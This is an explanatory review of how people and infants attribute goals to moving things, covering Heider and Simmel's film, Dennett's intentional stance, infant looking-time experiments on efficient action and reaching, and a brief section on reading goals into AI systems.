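# How people attribute goals: infants' expectation of efficient action, Bayesian inverse planning, and the reading of AI systems

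## Three ways to describe behaviour, and how goal attribution is studied

Goal attribution is the practice of explaining behaviour by an outcome, as when someone says that a cat is scratching at the door because it wants to go out. People constantly explain one another's behaviour this way, as well as that of animals, machines and AI systems. Developmental psychologists study how early the habit begins, cognitive scientists try to express the inference as a computation, and philosophers debate what makes such an explanation good. A goal here is the outcome the observer cites. Whether the cat or machine represents that outcome internally is a separate question.

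In a classic demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Thirty-three of the women described the actions of living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical version, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she turns up with another man, the two men fight, and she slips into a room to get out of the way. The other viewer described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but called the large triangle "he" near the end.

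A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons, so it proves little that they did. Their agreement about the large triangle is more interesting, since 35 of them described it with words like "aggressive", "bully" or "villain". They agreed less about the plot. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, while one saw an angry mother punishing two children who had come home late. The last group, 44 women, watched the film backwards. All but two still reported human actions, but they no longer agreed about what the characters were trying to do, and their stories ranged from a prisoner escaping his executioner to a man struggling with Fate.

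This is one film, and its makers designed it to look like a drama. But Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) note in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that such displays give adults an impression of mental states even when experimenters have told them not to look for any.

### One chess computer, three stances

In their own synopsis, Heider and Simmel also describe the triangles as fighting and the large one as winning. They explain that a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to understand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of difficulty central to his account of goals and beliefs. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how an opponent might predict a chess-playing computer's next move. Suppose the computer has just declined to capture a knight.

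From the physical stance, the observer works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, for example by tracing a key striking the paper to currents in particular circuits. In principle this predicts everything the machine will do, including malfunctions, but no one could keep track of so many variables. People therefore save the physical stance for simple breakdowns, such as a machine that isn't plugged in.

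From the design stance, the observer ignores the material and relies on what the parts are for. The program scores the available moves by looking a few turns ahead, the capture scored badly, and the program plays the move with the best score. Someone with the code and enough patience could work out the move exactly, provided nothing breaks. The design stance often takes far less knowledge. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance.

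The third way is the intentional stance, in which the observer treats the machine as a rational agent. In Dennett's account, the observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. The observer might say that the computer left the knight alone because it knew that taking it would lose it a rook, which it wanted to keep. This explanation requires the observer to know some chess but nothing about circuits or code.

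Predictions from the intentional stance are less reliable. Dennett calls them "very precarious" because they assume both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. A weakness in the program will make them fail without warning. They are also imprecise. In a typical chess position, the stance may leave half a dozen plausible moves, far fewer than the legal ones but still not a single answer. And they are hard to refute, because when one fails, people first revise what they think the agent knew or wanted, and only later doubt that it was rational. This flexibility is convenient in chess, but it makes claims about goals hard to test.

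A level of description is the vocabulary someone uses to describe a system, whether in terms of its physical parts, its design or rules, or its goals and beliefs. The three accounts of the spared knight are at different levels, and all of them can be true at once. Which one to use depends on the task. According to Dennett, the intentional stance suits someone playing against the machine, the design stance suits someone redesigning it, and the physical stance suits someone repairing it.

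Some real patterns in behaviour are visible only at the level of goals and beliefs, so talk of goals is not just a shorthand for people who can't work out the physics. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. They would miss that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

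### Three choices inside one attribution

Someone who says "The disc went into the house to hide" has made three separate choices, and could get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

Anything's behaviour can be described in terms of goals. Dennett's example is the lectern he was speaking from, which he credits with a desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world. This adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move. A thermostat is a harder case. It does turn the boiler off when it "believes" that the room is warm enough, but an engineer can predict this just as well from the mechanism. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests what describing behaviour in terms of goals can add. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and a physiological account is unlikely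 to reveal anything that those episodes share and other behaviour lacks. Saying that the animal is seeking food unites them. A simple thermostat has only one mechanism and one response, so it has no such variety for a goal to unite.

Observers also have to decide which thing has the goal. When the large triangle and the door move together, their movement doesn't show which is pushing the other, but every viewer said the triangle was moving the door. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, in which the triangle moves by itself and the door never does. Chasing is just as ambiguous. In the reversed film, the large triangle circles the house with the two small shapes behind it. Of the nine viewers who said clearly who was responsible for the movement, four said the small shapes were chasing the triangle and five said the triangle was leading them. With a chatbot there are more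 candidates, since the goal behind an odd answer might belong to the model, the company that trained it or the user who typed the request.

Observers must still choose which outcome is the goal. Fourteen viewers in the first group explained why the disc entered the house. Eleven said it was hiding or running for shelter, and one wrote that it did not want to be with the large triangle. The other two said the triangle pushed it in, which attributes the goal to the triangle instead of the disc. All of them saw the disc take the same path. Heider and Simmel conclude that observers cannot identify a motive from the movement itself and infer it from the surrounding events, including later ones. All nine viewers who explained why the large triangle entered the house said that it was following or pursuing the disc, probably because a chase inside the house comes next.

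### Looking times

Infants can't write down what they saw, as adults can, so psychologists measure how long they look. Studying infants matters because they may be capable of a form of goal attribution that requires no notion of beliefs or desires, in which they relate an action to its outcome and the visible obstacles (the "teleological stance").

A looking-time experiment usually begins with habituation, in which the infant sees the same event repeatedly until it loses interest. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives a typical criterion: looks on the last three trials average less than half the length of those on the first three. Habituation is meant to bring all the infants to a similar state, so that what they do next reflects the new material. Some studies instead show a fixed number of familiarisation trials. The infant then sees two test events,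 both variations on the familiar one. *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes* explains that one event meets the expectation the infant has built up and the other violates it, and that longer looking at either shows the infant can tell them apart. In *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, an experiment conducted over Zoom, a trial ended when the infant had looked away for two consecutive seconds, or after 30 seconds in total.

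Suppose that infants watch a disc travel to a house until they are bored. They then see two test events, one in which the disc goes to the house again and one in which it goes to a tree, and they look longer at the tree event. They may have expected the disc to go to the house, or they may just like trees. A control group helps to decide between these explanations. Its infants see the same test events after a different film that gives them no reason to expect the disc to go to the house, such as one in which it wanders about and never arrives anywhere. If both groups look longer at the tree event, the tree itself explains the longer looking. If only the first group does, the explanation must lie in what that group saw before the test.

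Even then, the visit to the tree is new to infants who have watched only visits to the house, and novelty alone makes infants look longer. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, compared the effects of novelty and violated expectation in six-month-olds. After habituation, each infant saw either a plainly new object or an object that the experimenters had covertly switched for another. Total looking time rose in both conditions and did not distinguish them, but social looking rose more for the covert switch. Careful experimenters therefore try to make the event that breaks the expectation look more like the habituation film than the other event does.

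Paulus (2022) argues that careful design is not enough, because the method depends on too many questionable assumptions, and that infant psychology should abandon it. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool that thousands of studies have used. A difference between groups is decent evidence that the infants treated the events differently. The claim that they *expected* one of the events is an interpretation, and how far to trust it depends on the experiment's controls.

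### Bayes' rule in words

Adults settle on one goal even when many would fit the behaviour. To explain how, Baker and colleagues propose that people run a model of planning in reverse, from actions back to goals, a process they call inverse planning. It uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior, its probability before the evidence, by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the posterior, the probability of that hypothesis after the evidence.

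In the disc example, suppose the disc enters the house just as the triangles start to fight, and the observer considers whether it is hiding or looking for something inside. With invented numbers, the observer starts by giving hiding a probability of 30% and looking for something 70%. If the disc wanted to hide, it would probably go in at that moment, say with probability 80%. If it was looking for something, it could go in at any time, so the probability that it would pick that moment is perhaps 10%. The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for hiding and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for looking for something. Hiding now has a probability of 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%, so the timing of one movement has made it the more likely goal.

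If both goals had made the movement equally likely, the observer would have stayed at 30%, no matter how many such movements the film showed. The rule also assigns no probability to "the triangle pushed it in", because that explanation was never on the list.

### Why the question matters for AI

People attribute goals to AI systems for the same reason that Dennett's player attributes them to the chess computer. They want to know what the system will do next, and the lower levels of description take too much work to use. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies Dennett's test to AI by asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent, rather than searching it for some mysterious extra property. He argues that a system's mechanical make-up does not settle the matter, since human beings consist of mindless cells.

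A commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Dennett's chapter, accepts the intentional stance as an account of how people think about agency but denies that it can support predictions of catastrophe. The commenter argues that the stance may have worked in every situation so far, but none of those situations involved human extinction, so its past success is no reason to expect it to work there. To support such a prediction, the commenter wants other evidence, such as details of how the system works inside.

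The objection also applies to cases much less extreme than extinction. A chess program that plays for checkmate and one that plays to capture as many pieces as possible will choose the same move in many ordinary positions. They will choose differently when giving up the queen forces checkmate. An observer who has seen only positions where both goals lead to the same move has no evidence favouring either goal, so their prediction about the queen comes entirely from their prior.

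## The jumping circle: infants expect efficient action

Suppose a small circle keeps jumping over a barrier and ending up next to a large circle. It may just be a thing that jumps, or it may be trying to reach the large circle. As with the two chess programs, both explanations fit until the situation changes. Once the barrier is gone, only the first explanation gives a reason to expect another jump, because a circle trying to reach the large one could now go straight to it. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this difference to test what one-year-olds expect.

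The infants watched a computer animation of two circles with a rectangle between them. The large circle swelled and shrank back to its original size, and the small one did the same. The small circle then moved towards the large one, stopped at the rectangle and returned to where it started. It set off again, jumped over the rectangle and kept going until it touched the large circle, after which both swelled and shrank once more. The direction of travel and the height of the jump varied, but the small circle always ended up touching the large one.

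A control group saw nearly the same film, except that the rectangle stood behind the small circle, and the circle jumped with nothing in its way. Once the infants had lost interest, both groups watched the same two test films, now without the rectangle. In one, the small circle made its usual jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle, along a path none of the infants had seen before.

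Infants in the first group looked longer at the jump, even though the straight path was the new event. If they had remembered the film only as a shape moving along a curve, they should have looked longer at the straight path because it was new. Instead, they behaved as if they had expected the circle to take the shortcut and the jump had surprised them.

The control group showed no clear preference, so a general liking for jumps can't explain the first group's result. Gergely and colleagues proposed that infants who had watched the circle jump over nothing saw no purpose in the jump, and so had no basis for predicting what the circle would do next. The lack of a clear preference is weak evidence for this explanation, because a liking for the new path and a liking for the livelier movement could also cancel each other out.

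*Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021), a student thesis that reviews this research, describes an experiment that complicates their proposal. Liu and Spelke (2017) showed six-month-olds an agent making high jumps over nothing. Some of the infants then saw test films that also had no barrier and, like the earlier control groups, showed no preference between a high jump and a lower one. Others saw films with a small barrier in the agent's way, and they looked longer when the agent kept to its high jump than when it switched to a lower one that suited the barrier better. These infants still expected efficient action from an agent they had watched waste effort. Liu and Spelke think that infants hold a general assumption that agents minimise effort, and suspend it only in the specific situation in which they have seen it fail.

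Liu and Spelke's experiment also gives evidence against a simpler explanation of the 1995 result, that the infants had merely learned to associate jumps with barriers and were surprised to see one without the other. The 1995 control group can't rule this out, because those infants had already seen plenty of jumps over nothing. Liu and Spelke's infants had too, but their second pair of test films showed a barrier with both jumps, so a learned association wouldn't explain why they looked longer at the higher one.

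### Action, outcome and constraint

Gergely and his colleague Csibra explain these results with a principle that they think infants apply to whatever they see moving. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) state that an outcome explains an action if and only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to bring about that outcome under the circumstances. They call this the principle of rational action. "Principle of efficient action" is a plainer name, since the experiments vary how much unnecessary movement the agent makes.

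The principle relates an action, an outcome and a constraint. In the habituation film, the action is the jump, the outcome is contact with the large circle, and the constraint is the rectangle, provided that the infant takes it to be solid. The jump is justified because it is the shortest route to the large circle that the rectangle leaves open. In the control film, the same jump leads to the same contact, but it is not justified because the rectangle doesn't block the way.

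In a later chapter, *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely argue that an infant who expects something to take the shortest path has already picked out an end point, because a path can only be the shortest path *to* somewhere. Infants also judge efficiency by more than length. They treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient, and they don't necessarily favour a short route if it means squeezing through a narrow opening. Until they learn more about what bodies can do, they may expect a person to make a biologically impossible movement if it looks like the most efficient one.

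If infants relate these elements to one another, they should be able to infer any one of them from the other two. The 1995 experiment tested whether infants could infer the action from the outcome and the new circumstances. Csibra, Bíró and colleagues tested the other two inferences in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (2003).

Researchers made a film of a chase to test whether infants infer an outcome they never see. A large ball follows a small one. The small ball slips through a narrow gap between two barriers, while the large ball goes around them and then continues in the direction the small ball took off the screen. The film never shows the large ball catching up. In one test the gap was wider, and 12-month-olds looked longer when the large ball took the same detour than when it followed the small ball through. In another test, with different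 infants, the film showed the area the balls had disappeared into. The small ball stopped there, and the infants looked longer when the large ball went past it and left than when it stopped beside it.

The second test had a weakness, since a ball going past might be more interesting to watch than a ball that stops. In *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, Wagner and Carey (2005) ran a new version that controlled for the total amount of movement in the test films. Twenty 12-month-olds saw the chase, and a control group saw a beginning that was not a chase, to check whether infants prefer one ending whatever comes before it. Wagner and Carey replicated the original result.

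To test whether infants infer an unseen constraint from an action, Csibra and colleagues returned to the jumping ball, now in three dimensions, and hid the space it jumped over behind a screen. When the screen disappeared, it revealed either an obstacle or nothing. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when there was nothing. Csibra (2003) points out in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that an empty space there breaks no physical law, so it is surprising only to someone who had assumed that the ball had a reason to jump.

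Nine-month-olds made neither of these inferences, although they do expect efficient action when the film shows them both the obstacle and the outcome. Csibra and colleagues suggest that the younger infants can't yet form hypotheses about things they haven't seen. By the end of the first year, infants seem to use the principle much as adults do when they see someone twist a corkscrew into a bottle and assume there must be a cork in it (Csibra's example).

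### When the circle may have been thrown

The circles in the 1995 film behave rather like animals. They swell and shrink, and the small one starts, stops and turns back without anything touching it. Several theories of the time held that such self-propelled movement is what leads infants to look for goals. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) tested this idea in three experiments, reported in *Goal attribution without agency cues*.

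In the first experiment, nine-month-olds already expected efficient action in such films, while six-month-olds did not. In the second, the researchers removed the signs of life. The small circle now came flying over the rectangle towards the large circle, and nothing in the film showed whether it was moving itself or had been launched. In the control film, the rectangle left room to pass underneath, so the circle did not need to fly over it. The infants who had seen the necessary flight looked longer when the circle followed the same curve with the rectangle gone. The control group formed no particular expectation. The third experiment ruled out the possibility that infants had transferred signs of agency from one object to another.

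Self-propulsion still makes some difference. Csibra reports that 12-month-olds attribute goals more readily to shapes that seem to move by themselves than to shapes that another object has launched. But they tend to attribute goals to launched shapes too, as long as the movement looks efficient. In their later chapter, Csibra and Gergely say that variation in what the agent does seems to be the only cue of agency reliably linked to goal attribution. Other researchers have found that infants also attribute goals to boxes and robots.

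This evidence suggests that infants attribute a goal to something mostly because its movement fits its surroundings. The principle is therefore useful for unfamiliar things, but it can easily mislead. When someone throws a ball over a fence to a friend, the ball also takes an efficient route, but the goal is the thrower's.

### Reasons without beliefs or desires

The title of the 1995 paper credited 12-month-olds with Dennett's intentional stance, which would mean they attribute beliefs and desires. Gergely and Csibra soon moved away from this claim.

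Premack and Premack had criticised the paper's appeal to rationality. They offered another model of the data, in which infants expect an "appropriate" change of means when the situation changes, and suggested a different test for goal attribution. Gergely and Csibra (1997), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, replied that the alternative model was a less precise version of their own, and that simpler processes could explain success on the alternative test. They seem to be right on the first point. With the rectangle gone, the circle could go straight, make a smaller jump or follow a wide curve. An infant needs some standard to pick out the straight line as the appropriate change, and efficiency is the obvious candidate.

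This defends the principle, but it doesn't show that infants think about minds. Gergely and Csibra softened their position on that question in the same reply. They now described infants as taking a *teleological stance*, which they suggested was a precursor of reasoning about mental states and did not yet involve such reasoning.

Csibra and Gergely's 1998 paper explains the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side". The first answer cites something that comes after the crossing, and people accept it if crossing was a sensible way to bring that outcome about. An ordinary causal explanation instead cites something that came before and made the event happen. The second answer cites an earlier state of the chicken, as a causal explanation would, but people still judge it by whether crossing the road was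 sensible given that desire.

To explain the circle's jump in the first way, infants need to know only that the rectangle is in the way now and that the small circle will be next to the large one later. They can rely on how they themselves see the world, without considering how things look to the circle. An adult might say that the small circle wants to reach the large one and thinks it can't go through the rectangle, but this leads to the same prediction as long as the circle's beliefs are true.

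Csibra and Gergely argue that explanations by belief and desire develop out of these simpler ones, and that adults still go through both stages. In the first stage, the observer relates the action to an outcome and to the circumstances that make the action a reasonable means to that outcome. In the second, the observer treats the outcome as something the agent desires and the circumstances as something it believes. The stages have to come in this order because desires are invisible, and observers usually work out what someone wants by asking which outcome would make sense of what the person is doing. Gergely and Csibra (2003) add in *Teleological reasoning in infancy* that the principle stays the same throughout, and only what people apply it to changes.

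The second stage takes extra work, but it has two benefits. The first is that it can explain actions that involve mistakes or pretence. Walking to an empty fridge to get milk doesn't make sense given the facts, but it does if the person believes there is milk inside. Csibra and Gergely compare this with the introduction of imaginary numbers, which allowed mathematicians to take the square roots of negative numbers. Most calculations still need only real numbers, and in their view most explanations of behaviour still need only the facts. The second benefit is that it gives an observer more ways to influence people. An observer who thinks only about outcomes and obstacles can change what someone does by getting in the way, while one who thinks about beliefs and desires can also inform, promise or plead.

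The main rival view is that infants attribute desires from the start, and that "to get to the other side" is a shorter way of saying that the chicken wanted to be there. In a weaker version, infants already understand that others have beliefs but save effort by ignoring them, since most beliefs are true. Csibra and Gergely concede that their experiments can't rule out the rival view, because they have no way to show that the infants didn't attribute a desire.

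Csibra and Gergely prefer their own account partly because it demands less of infants, who don't have to understand that minds represent the world. They also knew of no evidence that nine-month-olds have the other abilities that make up a theory of mind. Autistic children offered a test that could separate the two views, because they have specific difficulties with tasks that require them to attribute mental states. If goal attribution is only an abbreviated form of mental attribution, these children should do badly at it too. Csibra and Gergely expected that they would not. Csibra's 2003 review cites two later studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes just as typical children do. It also mentions chimpanzees, which seem to attribute goals although there was no evidence that they understand representational mental states.

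These cases are good evidence that goal attribution can work in a mind that has trouble with beliefs, but they don't show that a typical one-year-old attributes goals without attributing desires. The argument from age has also become weaker, because in their later chapter Csibra and Gergely accept evidence that even seven-month-olds attribute representational mental states. They treat the question as open there, and say that evidence of teleological understanding in infants doesn't show whether it depends on attributing mental states.

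An experiment could settle this only if the facts differed from the agent's beliefs. Suppose the rectangle disappeared while the small circle could not see it. An infant who goes by the facts should expect the circle to travel straight, while one who goes by the circle's beliefs should expect it to jump. In the films of 1995, 1999 and 2003, the circle's beliefs never differ from the facts. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) used a different kind of non-verbal experiment in which they did differ, and concluded that 15-month-olds understand that others can have false beliefs. But those infants were older than most who watched the circles, and Csibra and Gergely say it is not yet clear whether infants under one can use what they know about an agent's beliefs to judge whether its actions are efficient.

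### How strong the evidence is

The original experiments were small, as infant experiments usually are, so it matters whether their result holds across many studies. Wik's thesis combines 15 papers from 1995 to 2019, covering 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. In 36 experimental conditions, the infants first saw efficient action and then looked longer at the inefficient test film, with an average effect size (*d*) of 0.43, or a little under half a standard deviation. In 17 control conditions, where the action was inefficient from the start, the average was −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two sets of conditions is much too large to be explained by chance.

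The control result may also help explain why infants who saw pointless jumping showed no preference. If they had seen the film as just moving shapes, they should have preferred the new path. Wik reasoned that a pooled analysis should show this preference even if the single studies were too small to detect it, but none appeared. This fits the idea that infants look for a purpose in the jump and fail to find one, although two opposing preferences could also have cancelled out.

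The estimate of 0.43 may be too high. It comes from a student thesis, although the supervisor, who knows the field, checked the data for errors. The experimental conditions had about 20 infants each. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and the study with the largest effects tested only 14 infants. This pattern is typical when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Wik still considers 0.43 a good estimate, but did not correct it for missing studies. Results also varied between conditions much more than chance would produce, and the average hides that variation.

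A larger and more careful analysis, *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), combined 76 published and unpublished studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Some studies tested expectations about agents, including that they act efficiently, and others tested expectations about objects, such as that an unsupported ball will fall. Infants looked about two seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Correcting for possible publication bias lowered this to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method, which is still reliably above zero. There was no evidence that the effect differed between agents and objects.

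They also asked whether infants' surprise is just a reaction to visual novelty. For each study, they compared how long infants looked at the last habituation film and at the expected test film, which looks new but should not surprise them. Infants looked longer at the expected test film by 0.24 standard deviations, a difference about as large as the effect of unexpected events. But infants who habituated quickly reacted more strongly to visual novelty and no more strongly to unexpected events. If both effects came from a single reaction to changes on the screen, the speed of habituation should have affected both.

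This answers one of the oldest objections to looking-time research, but it doesn't establish what the infants expected. To determine that, we have to look at the films and controls in each experiment. The strongest evidence that infants expect efficient action is still the combination of the jumping circle, the hidden obstacle and Liu and Spelke's low barrier. The two pooled analyses are less independent than they look, because they share several experiments. A 2025 study of helping has since found the efficiency effect again in a control experiment.

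The two analyses found opposite trends with age. Wik found an effect of 0.19 at three and a half months, which is not reliably different from zero, 0.57 at 6 to 7 months, 0.32 at 8 to 10 months, and 0.83 at 12 to 14 months. Kunin and colleagues found that reactions to unexpected events were weaker in studies of older infants. Their sample stops at 12 months and includes the experiments on objects, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also warn that researchers may design simpler experiments for younger infants. If so, we can't learn much from either trend about how the ability develops.

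Some of the evidence comes from imitation rather than looking times. In an experiment by Meltzoff, 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and touch an object with his head, which made it light up. A week later, most of them did the same. Csibra describes a variation in which the adult first wrapped a blanket round her shoulders and held it tightly with both hands. Only a minority of infants copied her. She had used her head because her hands were occupied, but the infants could use their hands.

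## The reaching hand: object, place or movement as the goal

In the film of the jumping circle, there was only one thing for the circle to reach. Most actions are consistent with several goals. A woman who reaches toward a teddy bear on her left may want to get the bear, to touch whatever is on the left, or just to stretch her arm. These goals fit the reach equally well, but they lead to different predictions once somebody moves the bear.

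*Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach* (Woodward, 1998) tested whether infants see a reach as directed at an object or encode only its place or movement. Infants watched an actor reach repeatedly for one of two toys, a bear and a ball, set side by side on a small stage. Once the infants had lost interest, the toys changed places. The actor then reached either to the same side as before, now for the other toy, or to the new side for the original toy. Nine-month-olds and six-month-olds both looked longer when she took the other toy, even though her arm followed the same path as before. If they had remembered the reach by its movement or place, the reach to the new side should have surprised them more.

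Some infants saw a rod touch the toy instead of a hand, and they did not look longer when it later touched a different toy. A touch draws attention to the toy it lands on, so if infants who saw the hand had looked longer at the ball only because they had paid it little attention before, infants who saw the rod should have done the same. In a later review, Woodward concludes from this and other controls that neither repeated contact nor attention to the touched toy readily explains the result. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) report that other researchers have since extended the design to actors who pick the toy up and to agents that approach it with their whole body.

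Infants attributed goals to the circles in the launching experiments but not to the rod, perhaps because the circles flew over an obstacle while the rod had nothing in its way. Anything on a fixed track also goes straight to its endpoint, so when there is no obstacle to adjust to, infants may need another sign that an agent is involved, such as a human hand.

### What three-month-olds assume

Before the swap, the bear is always on the left, so infants can't tell from the reaches alone whether the goal is the bear or the left side. As with the two chess programs, what they expect after the swap must come from their prior. Woodward's infants seem to have already assumed that people reach for objects rather than places.

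In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) looked for this assumption in three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things. They ran five experiments with 20 or 24 infants each. To make it obvious that the reach achieved something, they had both toys change colour and a bell ring whenever the actor touched one of them. The table gives the average looking times at test.

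| What the infants saw first | Reach to a different object | Reach to a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one object in one place | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Reaches to one place for two objects | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| Reaches to one place for two objects, with a new arm path at test | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |
| A hand falling on one object in two places | 11.4 s | 11.6 s |

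After the ambiguous reaches, three-month-olds looked equally at both changes. Earlier researchers had found the same, and some concluded that infants this young don't see reaches as having goals. But when an actor followed the same toy to a second place, infants expected him to follow it to a third. When an actor kept reaching to the same side for whatever stood there, infants expected him to continue, even when a third object took that position. They formed each expectation within 14 reaches.

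In the fourth experiment, the actor moved to the middle of the room before the test, so his arm took a new path to both places. The infants still expected him to reach to the old place, which means they had learned more than an arm movement. The last experiment checked whether they were only keeping track of which toy a hand activated. The actor looked away and let the back of his hand drop onto the toy, which changed colour as usual. The infants formed no expectation. Woo and colleagues changed the actor's gaze, the type of movement and the part of the hand at once, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

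Woo and colleagues call the youngest infants "open-minded", meaning that they already assume a reach has a goal but don't assume what kind. This explains the pattern well, but the evidence that ambiguity made the difference is weaker than it looks in the table. Because of the pandemic, every experiment after the first took place over video calls instead of in the laboratory, with a different actor and a longer habituation phase. The difference between the ambiguous reaches and the reaches for one object in two places was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The researchers also don't know whether infants who learn that one person's goal is the bear conclude anything about other people's reaches.

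### Infants who have never picked anything up

Many psychologists have proposed that infants learn about goals from their own actions. On this view, infants reach for toys because they want them, and assume that other people do the same. The timing fits, since infants begin to reach for and grasp things at around four or five months, and five-month-olds already look longer when a hand reaches for a different toy.

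The best-known evidence comes from "sticky mittens", which are covered in Velcro so that three-month-olds can pick up soft toys by batting at them. After a few minutes with the mittens, infants respond to Woodward's test as older infants do.

Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) combined the mittens with a barrier like the one in the jumping-circle film. Three-month-olds watched a person in a mitten reach over the barrier for an object. The barrier then disappeared, and the person either repeated the roundabout reach or reached straight for the object. Infants who had worn the sticky mittens looked longer at the roundabout reach, as the principle of efficient action predicts, while infants without training did not.

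This is weaker support for learning from one's own actions than it first appears, because the training involved no barriers or detours and so can't have taught the infants about detours. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, conclude that the infants must have understood something about action beforehand. After the training, infants also attribute a goal to another person only if she wears the same kind of mitten and touches the same toys, which would be odd if they had just discovered what a goal is.

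Liu and colleagues suggest that the mittens simplify what infants see. It's hard to see how fingers lift a ball, because that depends on the ball's weight and the strength of the grip. With Velcro, touching the ball is enough to lift it. If this explanation is right, infants without training should also understand a reach that has an immediate and visible effect. Liu and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 152 untrained three-month-olds.

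When a gloved hand reached over a barrier and lifted a ball, infants showed no reliable preference between the roundabout and direct reaches they saw later. When the hand was bare, they looked slightly longer at the roundabout reach. The difference was much clearer when the ball lit up at the touch of a gloved finger. Infants then looked at the roundabout reach for 15.4 seconds and the direct one for 12.4. A control group, who saw the same reaches with the barrier behind the ball, where it blocked nothing, looked slightly longer at the direct reach. In another version, the hand stopped two centimetres short of the ball, which lit up half a second later, and the effect disappeared. Liu and colleagues found the same difference between the touch and gap versions in a preregistered replication with 52 new infants.

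These infants had never picked anything up, yet they connected the reach, its effect and the barrier. The experiments can't rule out that they learned to do so from three months of watching people. Liu and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation, that infants notice something has vanished from the path of a reach but have no general expectation that people act efficiently.

Liu and Almeida, in *Knowing before doing*, pooled individual data from 619 infants aged two to four months in published and unpublished studies of this kind, after removing 31 infants whose results had an outsized influence. In Woodward's task, the best-supported factor was whether the infants had seen unambiguous evidence of the goal. Such evidence added about 3.4 seconds to their looking at the unexpected reach. Mitten training added about one second, with a margin of error that included zero.

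This agrees with Woo and colleagues, but it isn't independent confirmation. Only three of the 18 conditions in that part of the analysis offered unambiguous evidence, and two of those three came from Woo and colleagues' own experiments. Liu is also an author of all three works.

There is still evidence that infants' own actions help them understand other people's. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, trained nine-month-olds to use a tool and found that the infants then understood other people's actions better, especially if they had started with weaker skills. *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical review, describes findings that six-month-olds who reach well are better at predicting other people's reaches, but notes that most evidence on this link comes from descriptive or correlational studies.

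The mittens' effect on reaching itself has also become doubtful. In *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to two weeks of mitten practice, two weeks of watching, or no training. The practice did not make the infants better at reaching. The study did not test goal attribution, but its result makes it less likely that the mittens affect goal attribution by improving infants' reaching.

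The strong claim, that infants have no notion of a goal until they have pursued goals of their own, now looks wrong. It was always somewhat puzzling, because it doesn't explain how infants come to see their own movements as having goals. The weaker claim, that practice teaches infants which goals usually go with which actions, is still plausible. Once infants often grab toys themselves, it makes sense for them to assume that other people's reaches are for toys too.

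### When the movement is the goal

In Woodward's design, infants who expect the arm to repeat its movement count as having missed the goal. But a person dancing alone in a room isn't trying to get an object or reach a place. In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) asked what adults think such a person is trying to do.

In one study, 128 adults watched an animated character called Tim jump, slide to one side and back, jump again, and slide to the other side and back. For 26 of the viewers, the scene also contained coloured balls and a box on each side, so that Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. All 26 said that he intended to do this. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Fifty of them said that he intended to make the movements themselves, for instance to jump and then slide. Another 33 imagined an outside goal, such as seeing over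 something.

These answers also shaped what the viewers expected next. Among those who saw the empty scene, 36 of the 43 who had named only the movement as the goal expected the left-right pattern to continue. Of the 26 who had named only an outside goal, 15 expected this, which is no better than chance. Most viewers who saw the balls expected Tim to break the pattern, because the last ball belonged in the box on the other side.

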